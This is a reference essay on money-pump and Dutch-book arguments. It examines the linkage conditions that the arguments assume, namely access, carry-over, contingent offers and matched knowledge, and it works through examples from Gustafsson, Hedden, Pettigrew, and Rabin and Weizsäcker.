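# What money-pump and Dutch-book arguments assume about linked trades

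## How separate choices are joined into a certain loss

In both money-pump and Dutch-book arguments, an agent makes choices that each look acceptable to it on their own but together produce a loss. In a money-pump argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts a sequence of trades and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. In a Dutch-book argument, an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief accepts a set of bets that lose money however the world turns out.

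Philosophers use money pumps to defend the standard theory of rational preference, and Dutch books to defend the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Both arguments need a fault in the agent and a linkage premise about the agent's surroundings, namely that trades join the separate choices so that their results combine into one overall gain or loss.

### Preferences, credences and four axioms

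An agent prefers one thing to another if they rank it higher, and is indifferent between the two if they rank them equally. Decision theorists apply these notions to prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and the description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. A job contract that will certainly be honoured is a prospect with one outcome, and a lottery ticket is a prospect with several.

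A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 1 in a claim is certain of it, and someone with credence 0.5 thinks it is as likely to be true as false.

The standard theory of rational preference is expected utility theory. It requires that some function u assign a number, a utility, to every outcome in such a way that the agent's ranking of prospects follows the average utility each one offers, weighted by probability:

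EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of X.

A prospect with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 2 has an expected utility of 6, so the agent ranks it above a sure outcome worth 5. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book that defends the theory by the method its title names, works with prospects that have finitely many possible outcomes. For these, four axioms together entail the theory:

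- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so it never lacks a ranking.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still has that preference after the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for it, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

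Utilities and axioms can sound remote from anything an agent might regret. The money pump ties them to a bill.

### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson opens with a story set in 1955. A dean has offered a candidate contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Two more contracts lie on his desk: B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because the title is grander and the salary only slightly lower. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in title.

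Each of these rankings makes some sense alone, but together they form a cycle. This violates transitivity, because an agent that ranks A above B and B above C should not rank C above A.

The dean has heard about her preferences and offers her contract C for a payment. She pays him $20 to exchange A for C. He then offers B, which she prefers to C, and she pays another $20 to exchange C for B. Finally, he offers A, the full professorship, which she prefers to B, and she pays a third $20 to exchange B for A. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, while the dean has B and C again and is ready to offer her C. If her preferences stay the same, ten rounds will cost her $600.

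According to Gustafsson, the example first appeared in a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. The term "money pump" came ten years later. The person who makes the offers, here the dean, is called the exploiter.

### The smallest Dutch book

The corresponding trick for beliefs needs only two bets. It assumes that an agent's credence in a claim determines the price the agent should consider fair for a bet on that claim. If the agent has credence 0.6, for example, it should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.

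Peterson (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives an example about rain. An agent has credence 0.6 that it will not rain today and credence 0.5 that it will. These add up to 1.1, but the laws of probability require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. A bookie sells the agent a ticket on each claim at the agent's own prices.

| Ticket | Price | Net result if it rains | Net result if it stays dry |
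|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 if it rains | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Pays $1 if it does not rain | $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both together | $1.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent has spent $1.10 to receive $1 and loses 10 cents whatever happens. The bookie doesn't need to predict the weather to profit. The loss grows with the size of the bets, so if each ticket paid $1,000, the agent would lose $100.

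An agent also faces a certain loss if their credences add up to less than 1. Suppose they add up to 0.9. The bookie now buys both tickets from the agent for a total of 90 cents. The agent must pay out $1 on one of them, and so again loses 10 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result, called the Dutch book theorem. For any set of betting rates that breaks the laws of probability, there are bets at those rates that guarantee a net loss to one side.

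The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who remarked in 1926 that a person with such beliefs could have "a book made against him by a cunning better". A book here is a set of bets. Nobody has established where "Dutch" comes from.

### What the world has to supply

The candidate with cyclic preferences loses nothing if she holds contract A and nobody offers her a trade. The agent with the odd beliefs about rain also loses nothing if nobody is selling tickets. The losses depend on four conditions in the agents' surroundings: access, carry-over, contingent offers and matched knowledge.

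Access means that the same exploiter, or the same environment, can put offers to the agent in every relevant situation. The dean holds all three contracts, has the authority to swap any of them for any other, and has the candidate in front of him. He needs all of this because her cycle consists of three rankings, and he has to make a trade against each. Suppose that contract B belonged to another university, which refused to deal. The dean could still sell her C for $20, but he would then have only A to offer, which she ranks below C. She would leave with a contract she prefers to her original one, at a price she was happy to pay.

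The offers can come from different people. If three clerks in three offices each made her one offer, she would still lose $60 overall, provided the offers reached her in the right order.

In Dutch-book arguments, theorists usually assume that a bookie can get the agent to bet. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes the usual set-up, in which the agent announces its odds and commits to taking bets at those odds for stakes of any size. Outside such a scenario, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent with faulty credences may never meet a clever bookie, or may decline to bet.

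Carry-over means that the agent keeps what she holds after one choice, and that it still counts at the next. In the second trade, the candidate gives the dean contract C in exchange for B. She can do this only because she got C in the first trade and still has it. Her payments carry over too, since all three come out of the same funds and she cares about the total.

Suppose the same three choices are made without this condition. They concern three separate one-year posts, and each year starts with a fresh contract that the candidate can pay $20 to change. In the first year she pays to be an assistant professor instead of a full one, in the second to be an associate instead of an assistant, and in the third to be a full professor instead of an associate. She has acted on the same three preferences and spent the same $60, but she has not bought back anything she already had, because each year's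 post ended before she made the next choice. In return for the money, she has spent each of the three years in a post she preferred to the alternative on offer.

In the rain-ticket example, carry-over means that both bets stay in force until the day ends and then pay into the same account. The "sure loss" of a Dutch book occurs only if the bets are actually placed and settled.

A third requirement, contingent offers, is that later offers can depend on the agent's earlier answers and on how chance events turn out. The dean offers the candidate B in exchange for C after she has accepted C. If she had refused C, that offer would have made no sense, and he would have needed a different one. The story involves no chance events, so it illustrates only the dependence on answers. The rain book needs neither kind of dependence, since the bookie can offer both tickets at once.

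Bets spread over time are different, because the bookie's plan may include a bet he will offer only if some event occurs. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, observes that a bookie cannot have such a plan unless he will be able to tell, at the right moment, whether the event has occurred.

The arguments also require matched knowledge, meaning that the exploiter can plan the sequence without knowing anything relevant that the agent does not know. One of Mahtani's examples shows why. Betty knows that someone has tossed a fair coin, but she has not seen the result. A bookie who has seen it offers her a ticket for 50 pence that pays £1 on heads, and he makes the offer only when the coin has landed tails. Betty loses every time she buys, even though there is nothing wrong with her credence of 0.5 in heads.

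In another of Mahtani's cases, an agent starts the morning with credence 1/2 that rain will stop the cricket, sees storm clouds gather, and by lunchtime has credence 3/4. A bookie who knew in advance that this change was coming, but not whether the match would be cancelled, could buy a ticket from the agent for 50 pence in the morning that pays £1 on cancellation, and sell an identical one back for 75 pence at lunch. The two tickets cancel out, so the agent loses 25 pence whether or not the match goes ahead. Because the agent has only responded to the weather, Mahtani lets the bookie see the agent's current credences at each moment, with no special access to later ones.

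Other writers impose much the same restriction. Armendt's cunning bettor knows the agent's advertised odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) describes both money pumps and Dutch books as the work of a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent.

Gustafsson thinks a money-pump argument is compelling only if the agent knows the whole set-up before the first offer, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. He also notes Rachael Briggs's alternative view that the important condition is that the exploiter behaves as the agent expects.

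By these standards, the dean's office is a borderline case. The dean and the candidate both know her preferences, the titles and the salaries, but only the dean knows what he will offer next. She learns of each offer only after completing the previous trade, so to fully satisfy the condition he would have to show her the entire schedule before she paid her first $20. She could then work out what she would do at the end and reason back to the beginning, a method known as backward induction. An agent who reasons this way can avoid the simple version of the pump, so Gustafsson builds other versions that work even against such agents.

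"Linkage premise" and the names of the four conditions are this reference's own labels. The nearest thing to them in the literature is Gustafsson's assumption that the money-pump situation is possible. His argument against cyclic preferences relies on it, and he lists it alongside several principles about rational choice. He calls it "substantial" because one could reject it if some outcomes cannot occur in the required sequence. He brings in the agent's advance knowledge through a separate principle, that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.

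Linkage is possible when such a sequence of offers could occur, and actual when the agent faces one or is likely to. Gustafsson assumes only that linkage is possible, and says explicitly that he does not take money-pump situations to be likely. For the candidate, linkage is actual from the moment she sits down in the dean's office.

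## Bets held at the same time: the step from each to all

In a synchronic Dutch book, such as the one on rain, the agent holds all the bets at the same time. One person receives all the payouts, so the net result is the total payout minus the total cost of the bets.

Nobody disputes that the bets add up to a sure loss if the agent takes them all, but the usual argument shows only that she would take each one on its own. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) fills the gap with a separate premise, which philosophers call the package principle: if she ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for the two together. In the rain example, the agent should pay 50 cents for one ticket and 60 cents for the other, but without this principle it doesn't follow that she should pay $1.10 for the pair.

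### Reasons to take either bet but not both

The principle fails in some ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. She would stake $2 on either of two bets for the chance to win enough for a magazine, but she won't take both, because if she lost both she would have to walk home. Her credences can still be coherent, since the second bet is worth less to her once she has taken the first.

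In "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986), Frederic Schick objects to Dutch-book arguments that an agent who already holds one bet may rationally value the next one differently than she would have valued it alone, so the bookie can't count on selling her the whole set at the separate prices. Armendt, who traces the objection back to a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg, thinks that the values of bets generally add up, and that Dutch-book arguments may assume this.

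Defenders can answer the bus passenger example by changing the bets or the agent. They can keep the stakes small, or make the tickets pay in units of utility instead of money. David Christensen restricts the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally, so the second $2 is worth as much to them as the first.

If a simple agent's credences are also coherent, the package principle follows. The expected value of two wagers held together then equals the sum of their separate expected values:

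E(W₁ + W₂) = E(W₁) + E(W₂).

But the argument is aimed at agents with incoherent credences, and the equation can fail for them. Pruss (2019) distinguishes two rules for an agent who receives a series of offers. She can accept a wager whenever its expected utility is positive, or only when it improves the expected utility of everything she has accepted so far. The rules always agree if her credences are coherent, but can differ if they are not. So for the agents the argument targets, the package principle is a substantive assumption even when every dollar counts the same.

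### Three tickets on a cup final

The disagreement is easiest to see in the Dutch book that philosophers use to defend additivity, the law that if A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" must equal the credence in A plus the credence in B.

Suppose that only one team can win a cup. A fan has credence 0.3 that Ashford will win it (A), 0.3 that Barton will (B), and 0.8 that one or the other will. The last credence should be 0.6, the sum of the first two. A bookie trades with her in tickets on A, on B, and on A or B, each of which pays $1 if its bet wins. Since she overvalues the ticket on A or B, the bookie sells her that one and buys the two single tickets from her.

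| Fan's trade | Price | Ashford wins | Barton wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a ticket on A | Receives $0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |
| Sells a ticket on B | Receives $0.30 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Buys a ticket on "A or B" | Pays $0.80 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 |
| All three | Pays $0.20 net | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

At these prices she is indifferent to each trade taken alone. To make her prefer making each trade, the bookie can improve each price by a cent and still make 17 cents.

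Now suppose the fan works out before each trade what her whole holding would be worth afterwards. The first sale brings in 30 cents and leaves her owing $1 if Ashford wins. She values that debt at 30 cents, so she breaks even. After the second sale she would have 60 cents and owe $1 if either team won. Her credence that one of them will win is 0.8, so she values that debt at 80 cents. The second sale would leave her 20 cents worse off, so she refuses it or asks for 50 cents instead of 30.

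Changing the order does not help the bookie. If she first buys the combined ticket for 80 cents, and he then offers her 30 cents for a ticket on Ashford, accepting would leave her with the equivalent of a ticket on Barton for 50 cents. She thinks such a ticket is worth 30 cents, so she again refuses the second trade.

She might instead value the double debt by adding her separate credences in A and B, which puts it at only 60 cents and makes the second sale look fair. But then she stops at the third trade, which would turn a holding she values at zero into a certain loss of 20 cents. Either way, the bookie never completes his book. Her two valuations of the same debt still differ by 20 cents, and some philosophers think this difference is the real fault.

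In the betting scenario that Armendt describes, an agent has committed herself to any bets at her posted odds, so she can't turn down the second or third. But then the rules of the game link the bets, and the loss mainly shows that it was unwise to post those odds under those rules.

Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, agrees that an agent who cares about the net outcome of all her transactions has no clear reason to make all three bets. He therefore imagines a counterpart who has the same credences but, whenever she is offered a bet, cares only about the money she will make on that one transaction. She takes every bet and loses 20 cents. Schwarz argues that the fault must lie in her credences, because her desires are weird but not irrational and she always maximises expected utility. He concludes that the original agent's credences must be irrational too, since they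 are the same.

Schwarz isn't entirely happy with the premise that the counterpart is irrational to make choices that add up to a sure loss. By stipulation, she doesn't care about her net wealth. I think this is more than a minor problem, because her acceptance of every bet depends on her not caring about the total, and the total was the only thing wrong with the bets.

### Incoherent credences that no bookie can exploit

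Brian Hedden's *Incoherence without Exploitability* (2013) objects to an earlier step, the claim that an agent's credence in a proposition fixes her price for a bet on it. Hedden thinks bets should be treated like any other action, so the agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility, using her credences as the probabilities even if they are incoherent.

Suppose she has credence p in a claim and q in its negation. A $1 ticket on the claim at price n then has an expected value of

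p(1 − n) − qn,

which is zero when n = p/(p + q). This fair price equals her credence p only if p and q add up to 1 (or if p is 0). So the standard argument takes for granted that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is one of the things it should prove.

An example from Pruss (2014) shows the difference. An agent has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. In the standard book, she pays $5.50 for a ticket that wins $10 if the claim is true and $5.50 for another that wins $10 if it is false. On Hedden's formula, each ticket is worth only $5 to her, since 0.6/1.2 is a half, so she buys neither. Pruss also warns that the usual statement of the Dutch book theorem is not exactly true.

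Hedden goes further and describes incoherent credences against which no book is possible at all. His example uses three possible worlds, which can be pictured as three runners, exactly one of whom will win a race. The agent's credences are:

- 0.7 that runner 1 wins, and 0 for each of the others
- 0.8 that the winner is 1 or 2, and 0.8 that it is 1 or 3
- 0 that the winner is 2 or 3
- 0.9 that one of the three wins.

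These numbers violate additivity, because 0.7 + 0 is not 0.8, and they also give a certain truth less than full credence. But she gives positive credence to every claim that is true if runner 1 wins, and credence 0 to its negation. So when she evaluates a bet that would lose money if runner 1 wins, she gives the loss positive weight and any gain zero weight, and she refuses the bet. Since none of the bets she accepts loses money if runner 1 wins, no set of them can guarantee a loss.

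Not everyone with incoherent credences can escape this way. If the football fan has credences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 in the negations of her three claims, her credences in each claim and its negation add up to 1, and Hedden's formula gives the prices in the table. She can avoid the loss only by considering all her bets together.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, offers two replies to Hedden. In one, he lets an agent with incoherent credences use either pricing rule, and calls her credences irrational if they merely permit a set of choices with a certain loss. He supports this with the case of Dima, who has credence 0.01 that it will rain and credence 0 that it won't. Hedden's rule makes her willing to pay £99 for a £100 ticket on rain, but she thinks rain very unlikely, so surely she may refuse. Pettigrew admits that the older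 rule also has awkward consequences. Someone with credence 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation would have to pay £98 for a £100 ticket, risking £98 to win £2 when she is equally confident of both outcomes.

His other reply accepts Hedden's rule and drops the book. Pettigrew gives Hedden's agent one choice between two options, with these utilities:

| Option | Runner 1 wins | Runner 2 wins | Runner 3 wins | Value by the agent's credences |
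|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Second | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

The first option is better whoever wins, but she picks the second. She makes only one choice, so the package principle isn't involved.

The result depends on how she groups the outcomes. Pettigrew groups those with equal utility, so runners 2 and 3 go together for the first option and runners 1 and 2 for the second. If she considered each runner separately, the second option would be worth only 0.7 × 74 = 51.8 to her and she would choose correctly. Hedden can accept much of this. Pettigrew reports that Hedden counts credences as irrational when different groupings lead to incompatible demands. But Hedden doesn't think a bookie is needed to find out that the credences are irrational, or that a bookie could always find this out.

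Pettigrew also proves that an agent who follows Hedden's rule will rank the better option higher in every such case if and only if her credences are ordinary probabilities multiplied by some constant above 0 and no greater than 1. This leaves out only the requirement that whatever is certain to be true gets credence 1. To establish that, he returns to the older pricing rule in the special case where the negation has credence 0, and a single bet is enough.

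### Two decisions and no bookie

Payoffs can also add up without anyone trying to exploit the agent. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 students two hypothetical decisions and told them to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | A 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing | 16% |
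| Second | A sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | A 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing | 87% |

Of the students, 73% chose both the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750. The second combination has the same probabilities, but each outcome is $10 better. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations to 86 respondents, all of them chose the second.

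Choosing the worse combination is a slightly weaker failing than falling for a Dutch book, because if the two gambles are settled by separate draws, someone who chooses it may still come out ahead by luck. Economists say that the better combination has first-order stochastic dominance over the worse one, which means that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given result, and a better chance of reaching some.

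In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) call making each decision separately "narrow bracketing". Their theorem covers anyone who decides this way, ranks all the available gambles, prefers more money to less, and for every gamble has a sure sum she finds exactly as good. Unless her preferences have constant absolute risk aversion, there is a pair of independent decisions, each between two options, in which she will choose a dominated combination.

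An agent has constant absolute risk aversion if the amount she would give up to avoid a gamble doesn't change when all its payoffs go up or down by the same sum. This is true, for example, if her utility function is −e^(−rx), with r above 0, or if she is indifferent to risk. Most people don't seem to have such preferences.

Tversky and Kahneman's example shows how the proof works. Their second gamble is the first with $1,000 taken off every payoff. The first has an average payoff of $250, so someone who prefers a sure $240 gives up $10 on average to avoid the risk. The second has an average payoff of −$750, so someone who prefers it to a sure loss of $750 refuses to avoid the same risk even when doing so would take nothing off the average. Someone who makes both choices could reverse them and still have one gamble with the same risk, plus an extra $10. The same construction works for any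 gamble that a person would pay more to avoid at one level of payoffs than at another.

For a person with constant absolute risk aversion, an independent gamble elsewhere does not change which option is best, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. But Rabin and Weizsäcker note that if the gambles can depend on the same events, de Finetti's version of the Dutch book theorem implies that anyone who makes each decision separately and is not risk-neutral will choose a dominated combination in some series of decisions.

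Their experiments used Tversky and Kahneman's question with real payoffs, which were scaled down to pounds and added to each participant's overall payment. They also surveyed the general US population using large hypothetical sums. Some participants made the two decisions separately, while others chose directly among the combinations.

| Experiment | Dominated choice, two decisions | Dominated choice, combinations shown |
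|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, hypothetical | 73% | 0% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, real money | 28% | 0% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, US survey, hypothetical | 66% | 6% |

The laboratory groups were small, with 53 people making separate decisions and 45 seeing the combinations, but the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance. The share making the dominated choice also rose with the stakes, from 34% to 54% when hypothetical payoffs were a hundred times larger.

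Another pair of decisions in the survey gave a result that doesn't fit. About half of the participants chose a dominated combination, and 29% still did so when they could see the combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this. They estimate that people made about 89% of their decisions across the survey separately, though the estimate assumes everyone has the same underlying preferences. They don't estimate how often such pairs of decisions come up in ordinary life, or how much people lose by them.

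The experimenters' payment rule adds the results of both decisions, as the bookie's tickets did for the fan, but nobody needs to find a victim or profit from the mistake. Looking at the total stops the fan from completing a book that her incoherent credences would otherwise allow. It also helps the participants, but they already knew the exact probabilities, and most of them went wrong only because they didn't look at the total.

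### When the payoffs stay in separate accounts

The results of the bets add up as long as they count together for the person making the choices, even if the bets pay out in different goods. If the fan's three tickets paid in air miles, book tokens and meal vouchers, and she valued a unit of each equally, she would still end up 20 units worse off whoever won.

Suppose instead that the fan is a trustee with three clients, whose money she may not mix, and that she makes one of the three trades for each. If Ashford wins, the first client loses 70 cents, the second gains 30 and the third gains 20. If neither team wins, the first two gain 30 cents each and the third loses 80. No client faces a certain loss, and each has a bet that is fair by the trustee's credences. The bookie still makes his 20 cents, but no one on the other side bears the combined loss, so the three-ticket argument for additivity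 fails in this case.

Other parts of the case for coherent credences still hold, because they need only one client's account. Under the standard pricing rule, a trustee with credence 0.9 in something certain to be true would sell a ticket on it for 90 cents on a client's behalf. The ticket is bound to pay $1, so the client loses 10 cents on a single bet.

Pettigrew's method can even recover the case against the trustee's violation of additivity without combining bets. Suppose she must choose between two options for a single client. The first pays 11 units if Ashford wins, 12 if Barton wins and 13 if neither does. The second pays 10 units if either team wins and 10.5 if neither does. The first option is better in every case. But if the trustee groups equal outcomes together and has credence 0.2 that neither team wins, she values the first at 9.5 and the second at 10.1, so she wrongly chooses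 the second.

The mistake in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment disappears if the two choices are for different clients. A trustee who takes the sure $240 for one client and the risky loss for another has given each the option she thinks best. If she reversed both choices, the first client would gain $10 more on average but bear a risk, and the second would face a sure loss, which the trustee ranks below the risky one.

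## Cyclic preferences: what each offer in the pump does

An agent can avoid a Dutch book whose bets are all offered at once by adding them up before she takes any. The trades in a money pump come one after another, so she has to look ahead to get the same protection. How much looking ahead helps depends on what the exploiter does when she refuses an offer.

The candidate in the dean's office prefers contract A (full professor) to B (associate), B to C (assistant), and C to A. A-minus is contract A less a payment small enough that she still prefers A-minus to B. Gustafsson calls A-minus a "souring" of A because it is certainly worse in one respect she cares about and otherwise the same. Since she prefers C to A, we assume she also prefers C to A-minus. This time she knows the whole schedule of offers in advance, and her preferences don't change along the way.

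### Foresight stops the standard pump

The dean charged for each of his three trades, but one payment is enough. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) therefore uses a pump that charges only for the last trade. The dean offers to swap the candidate's A for C, then C for B, then B for A-minus, which is A less the payment. He stops as soon as she refuses. If she judges each offer on its own, she accepts all three and ends up with A-minus.

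Suppose instead that she uses backward induction, predicting her last choice first:

- At the third offer she would hold B and could have A-minus. She prefers A-minus, so she would accept.
- At the second offer she would hold C and could have B. But she now knows that B would turn into A-minus, and she prefers C to A-minus, so she would refuse.
- At the first offer she holds A and can have C. She knows that she would stop there, and she prefers C to A, so she accepts.

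She ends up as an assistant professor and has paid nothing. If the dean charged $20 for every trade, as in the original story, she would pay $20 for C and stop.

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz shows that this protection holds for cycles of any length and pumps with any number of rounds. If the agent makes the first trade, she has correctly predicted where she will end up, so she must prefer that outcome to what she started with. She will also stop before completing the cycle, because if she expected to end up with a contract she had already held, she would do better to stop the first time she held it, when she had paid less.

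All this depends on a refusal ending the trade. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* illustrates this with Jones, who has cyclic preferences about ice cream and meets a seller who knows about them. Jones can count on keeping what she has by refusing the first deal only if her refusal would end the offers. In the standard pump a refusal does end them, because the dean makes each later offer only if the agent has accepted the one before.

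### An exploiter who repeats refused offers

Rabinowicz repairs the pump by making the exploiter persistent. The dean now has three rounds, and if the candidate refuses an offer, he repeats it in the next round. What she holds at the end depends only on how many times she has traded.

| Trades made in three rounds | Final holding |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A-minus |

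She prefers each row after the first to the row above it. In the last round she will accept whatever the dean offers, because it moves her down one row and no more offers follow. She knows this in the second round, so she is again choosing between one row and the next, and she accepts. In the first round she therefore expects to trade twice more whatever she does now, which would leave her with B if she refuses and A-minus if she accepts. She prefers A-minus to B, so she accepts, and she ends up paying for the contract she started with.

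She could still keep A for free by refusing three times. But she knows she would not refuse the later offers, so refusing the first one would not let her keep A. Rabinowicz proves the result holds for any number of options and rounds, as long as the payments never grow large enough to reverse one of her preferences.

The dean has to persist with the first offer, C, as well as the second, B. If he would repeat the offer of B but accept a refusal of C as final, the candidate would foresee that accepting C would lead to B and then to A-minus, so she would refuse C and keep A.

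The repaired pump has its own weakness, because it relies on backward induction. This method assumes that the agent would choose rationally, and would expect to keep doing so, even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson shows how the pump fails without this assumption. Suppose the candidate thinks that accepting the first offer would be a mistake, and that after making it she would make others, turning down the next two offers and staying with C. If she refuses the first offer, she expects to choose rationally from then on and end up with B. She prefers B to C, so accepting would be a mistake, as she thought. Her predictions are consistent, because every irrational choice she predicts would follow an earlier one.

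Rabinowicz answered that an agent in a short pump would have too little evidence against herself to stop trusting her own rationality, and could treat one or two lapses as isolated mistakes. Dougherty replies that this does not cover agents who had little confidence in their rationality to begin with, since a single lapse may be enough to make them lose it. Even a fairly confident agent who found that she had refused twice, against her own reasoning, might think this too much of a coincidence.

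### Paying before the other offers arrive

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by turning the order of the offers around. In their Upfront Money Pump, accepting an offer ends the dealing and refusing leads to the next one:

1. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A for $20, with no more offers to follow. This is A-minus.
2. If she refuses, he offers her B for A.
3. If she refuses that too, he offers her C for A. If she refuses C as well, she keeps A for free.

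At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At the second she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is in effect choosing between A-minus and B. She prefers A-minus, so she pays the $20.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a tree like this "BI-terminating" because at every point, backward induction recommends a choice that ends the dealing. In such a tree, they need to assume only that the candidate stays rational, and trusts her own rationality, at points she can reach without making a mistake.

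The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. Then when the dean offers B, the candidate has made no mistake and still trusts herself. Now suppose that refusing B is also rational. She would then reach the offer of C without a mistake, and she would accept it. But she can foresee this when the dean offers B, and she prefers B to C, so refusing B is not rational and she would take B. When the dean first asks for his $20, she can foresee that she would take B. Since she prefers A-minus to B, refusing to pay is not rational either.

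The same proof fails for the pump with repeated offers. If refusing the first offer there is rational, the candidate will end up with B. A contradiction would require showing that accepting it would have led her to A-minus. But accepting may have been a mistake, and the weaker assumption doesn't cover what she would do after a mistake. She might stop at C, which would produce no contradiction because she prefers B to C.

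*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) had already described a case in which an agent with cyclic preferences defeats herself even without the contested assumption. But she only misses a gain, and nobody profits from her. In one version, she starts with A and could trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A plus a bonus. She refuses the first trade because she prefers A to B and foresees that she would stop at B, so she never gets the bonus. For years Rabinowicz thought that real exploitation would need the stronger assumption, until the upfront pump showed otherwise.

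### Taking the offers away one at a time

The upfront pump has only three offers, so it is easy to check what each contributes. The following test, which is this reference's own, removes one offer at a time and assumes that the candidate knows which remain. Everything else stays the same: her preferences, her use of backward induction, the order of the remaining offers, and the rule that accepting any of them ends the dealing.

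| Offers, in order | What she does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| A-minus, B, C | Pays at once | A-minus |
| A-minus, B | Refuses both | A |
| A-minus, C | Refuses to pay, takes C | C |
| B, C | Takes B | B |

Without the offer of C, she has no reason to take B, because she prefers A to B and taking B would lead to no further offer. She can therefore count on keeping A for free, so she turns down the chance to pay for it.

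If she won't be offered B, she knows that refusing to pay will lead to C, which she prefers to both A and A-minus. So she refuses and leaves with a contract she likes better than the one she brought.

Without the first offer, she takes B because she expects that she would otherwise take C. She prefers A to B and could have kept A, but with cyclic preferences there is always another option she would rather have had. If she had kept A, she would have preferred C, and if she had taken C, she would have preferred B. Ending up with a less preferred option therefore can't distinguish exploitation. Paying for A is different, because A-minus is worse than A in one respect and better in none, whereas B has a lower title but a higher salary. The dean has also had to give up contract B to get A back, and may be no better off.

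Gustafsson has another reason for setting this limit. In some infinite series of offers, agents with reasonable preferences also end up with less than they could have had. If that alone showed irrationality, the method would classify everyone as irrational.

A pump by John Cantwell has the same difficulty. The agent first chooses one of three pairs: A-minus or B, B-minus or C, C-minus or A. She will take the soured option from whichever pair she picks, so she always pays for something she could have had for free through another pair. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that she need not have started with the thing she pays for. She might start with A and end up with C-minus, which she prefers to A, and the exploiter would have had to give up C.

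The upfront pump therefore requires all three offers, and they must belong to a single decision tree. Suppose the dean instead made her the offers on three separate occasions, none leading to another, and she held a fresh contract A each time. She would refuse A-minus and B, accept C, and be glad of that trade.

The order of the offers matters too. Of the six possible orders, she pays only in A-minus, B, C. In the other five, she takes B if it comes first, and in the remaining three she ends up with C. So an environment that contains all three offers does not necessarily exploit her, even if they reach her one after another.

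### Two offers that the dean never makes

The test shows that the offers of B and C are essential, but the dean never makes them, because the dealing ends once the candidate pays her $20. She pays because she expects that otherwise she would trade A for B. She would make that trade because she expects that otherwise she would trade A for C.

She pays the $20 to stop the offers. If the dean took the money and offered B and C anyway, she would foresee ending up with B and $20 poorer, so she would refuse to pay. The upfront pump therefore works only if the dean makes the later offers when she refuses and withholds them when she pays. It relies on contingent offers as much as the standard pump does, but here they depend on her refusals.

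The dean must be able to supply contracts B and C, even though he will never hand them over. If he couldn't supply them but the candidate believed he could, he could still collect his $20 by bluffing. But he would then know something relevant that she does not, which the condition of matched knowledge rules out.

In larger versions of the pump, the offers that are never made far outnumber the one that is. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the pump to cycles of any length by adding one offer for each further option. They also describe a ruinous version for an agent who would always pay one more cent to move to an option she prefers, however much she has already spent. The last offer in the tree is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. Since each offer costs a cent more than the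 next, the tree contains 100,000,002 offers. The dean makes only the first, because she accepts it, but she has to expect every offer at its point in the tree.

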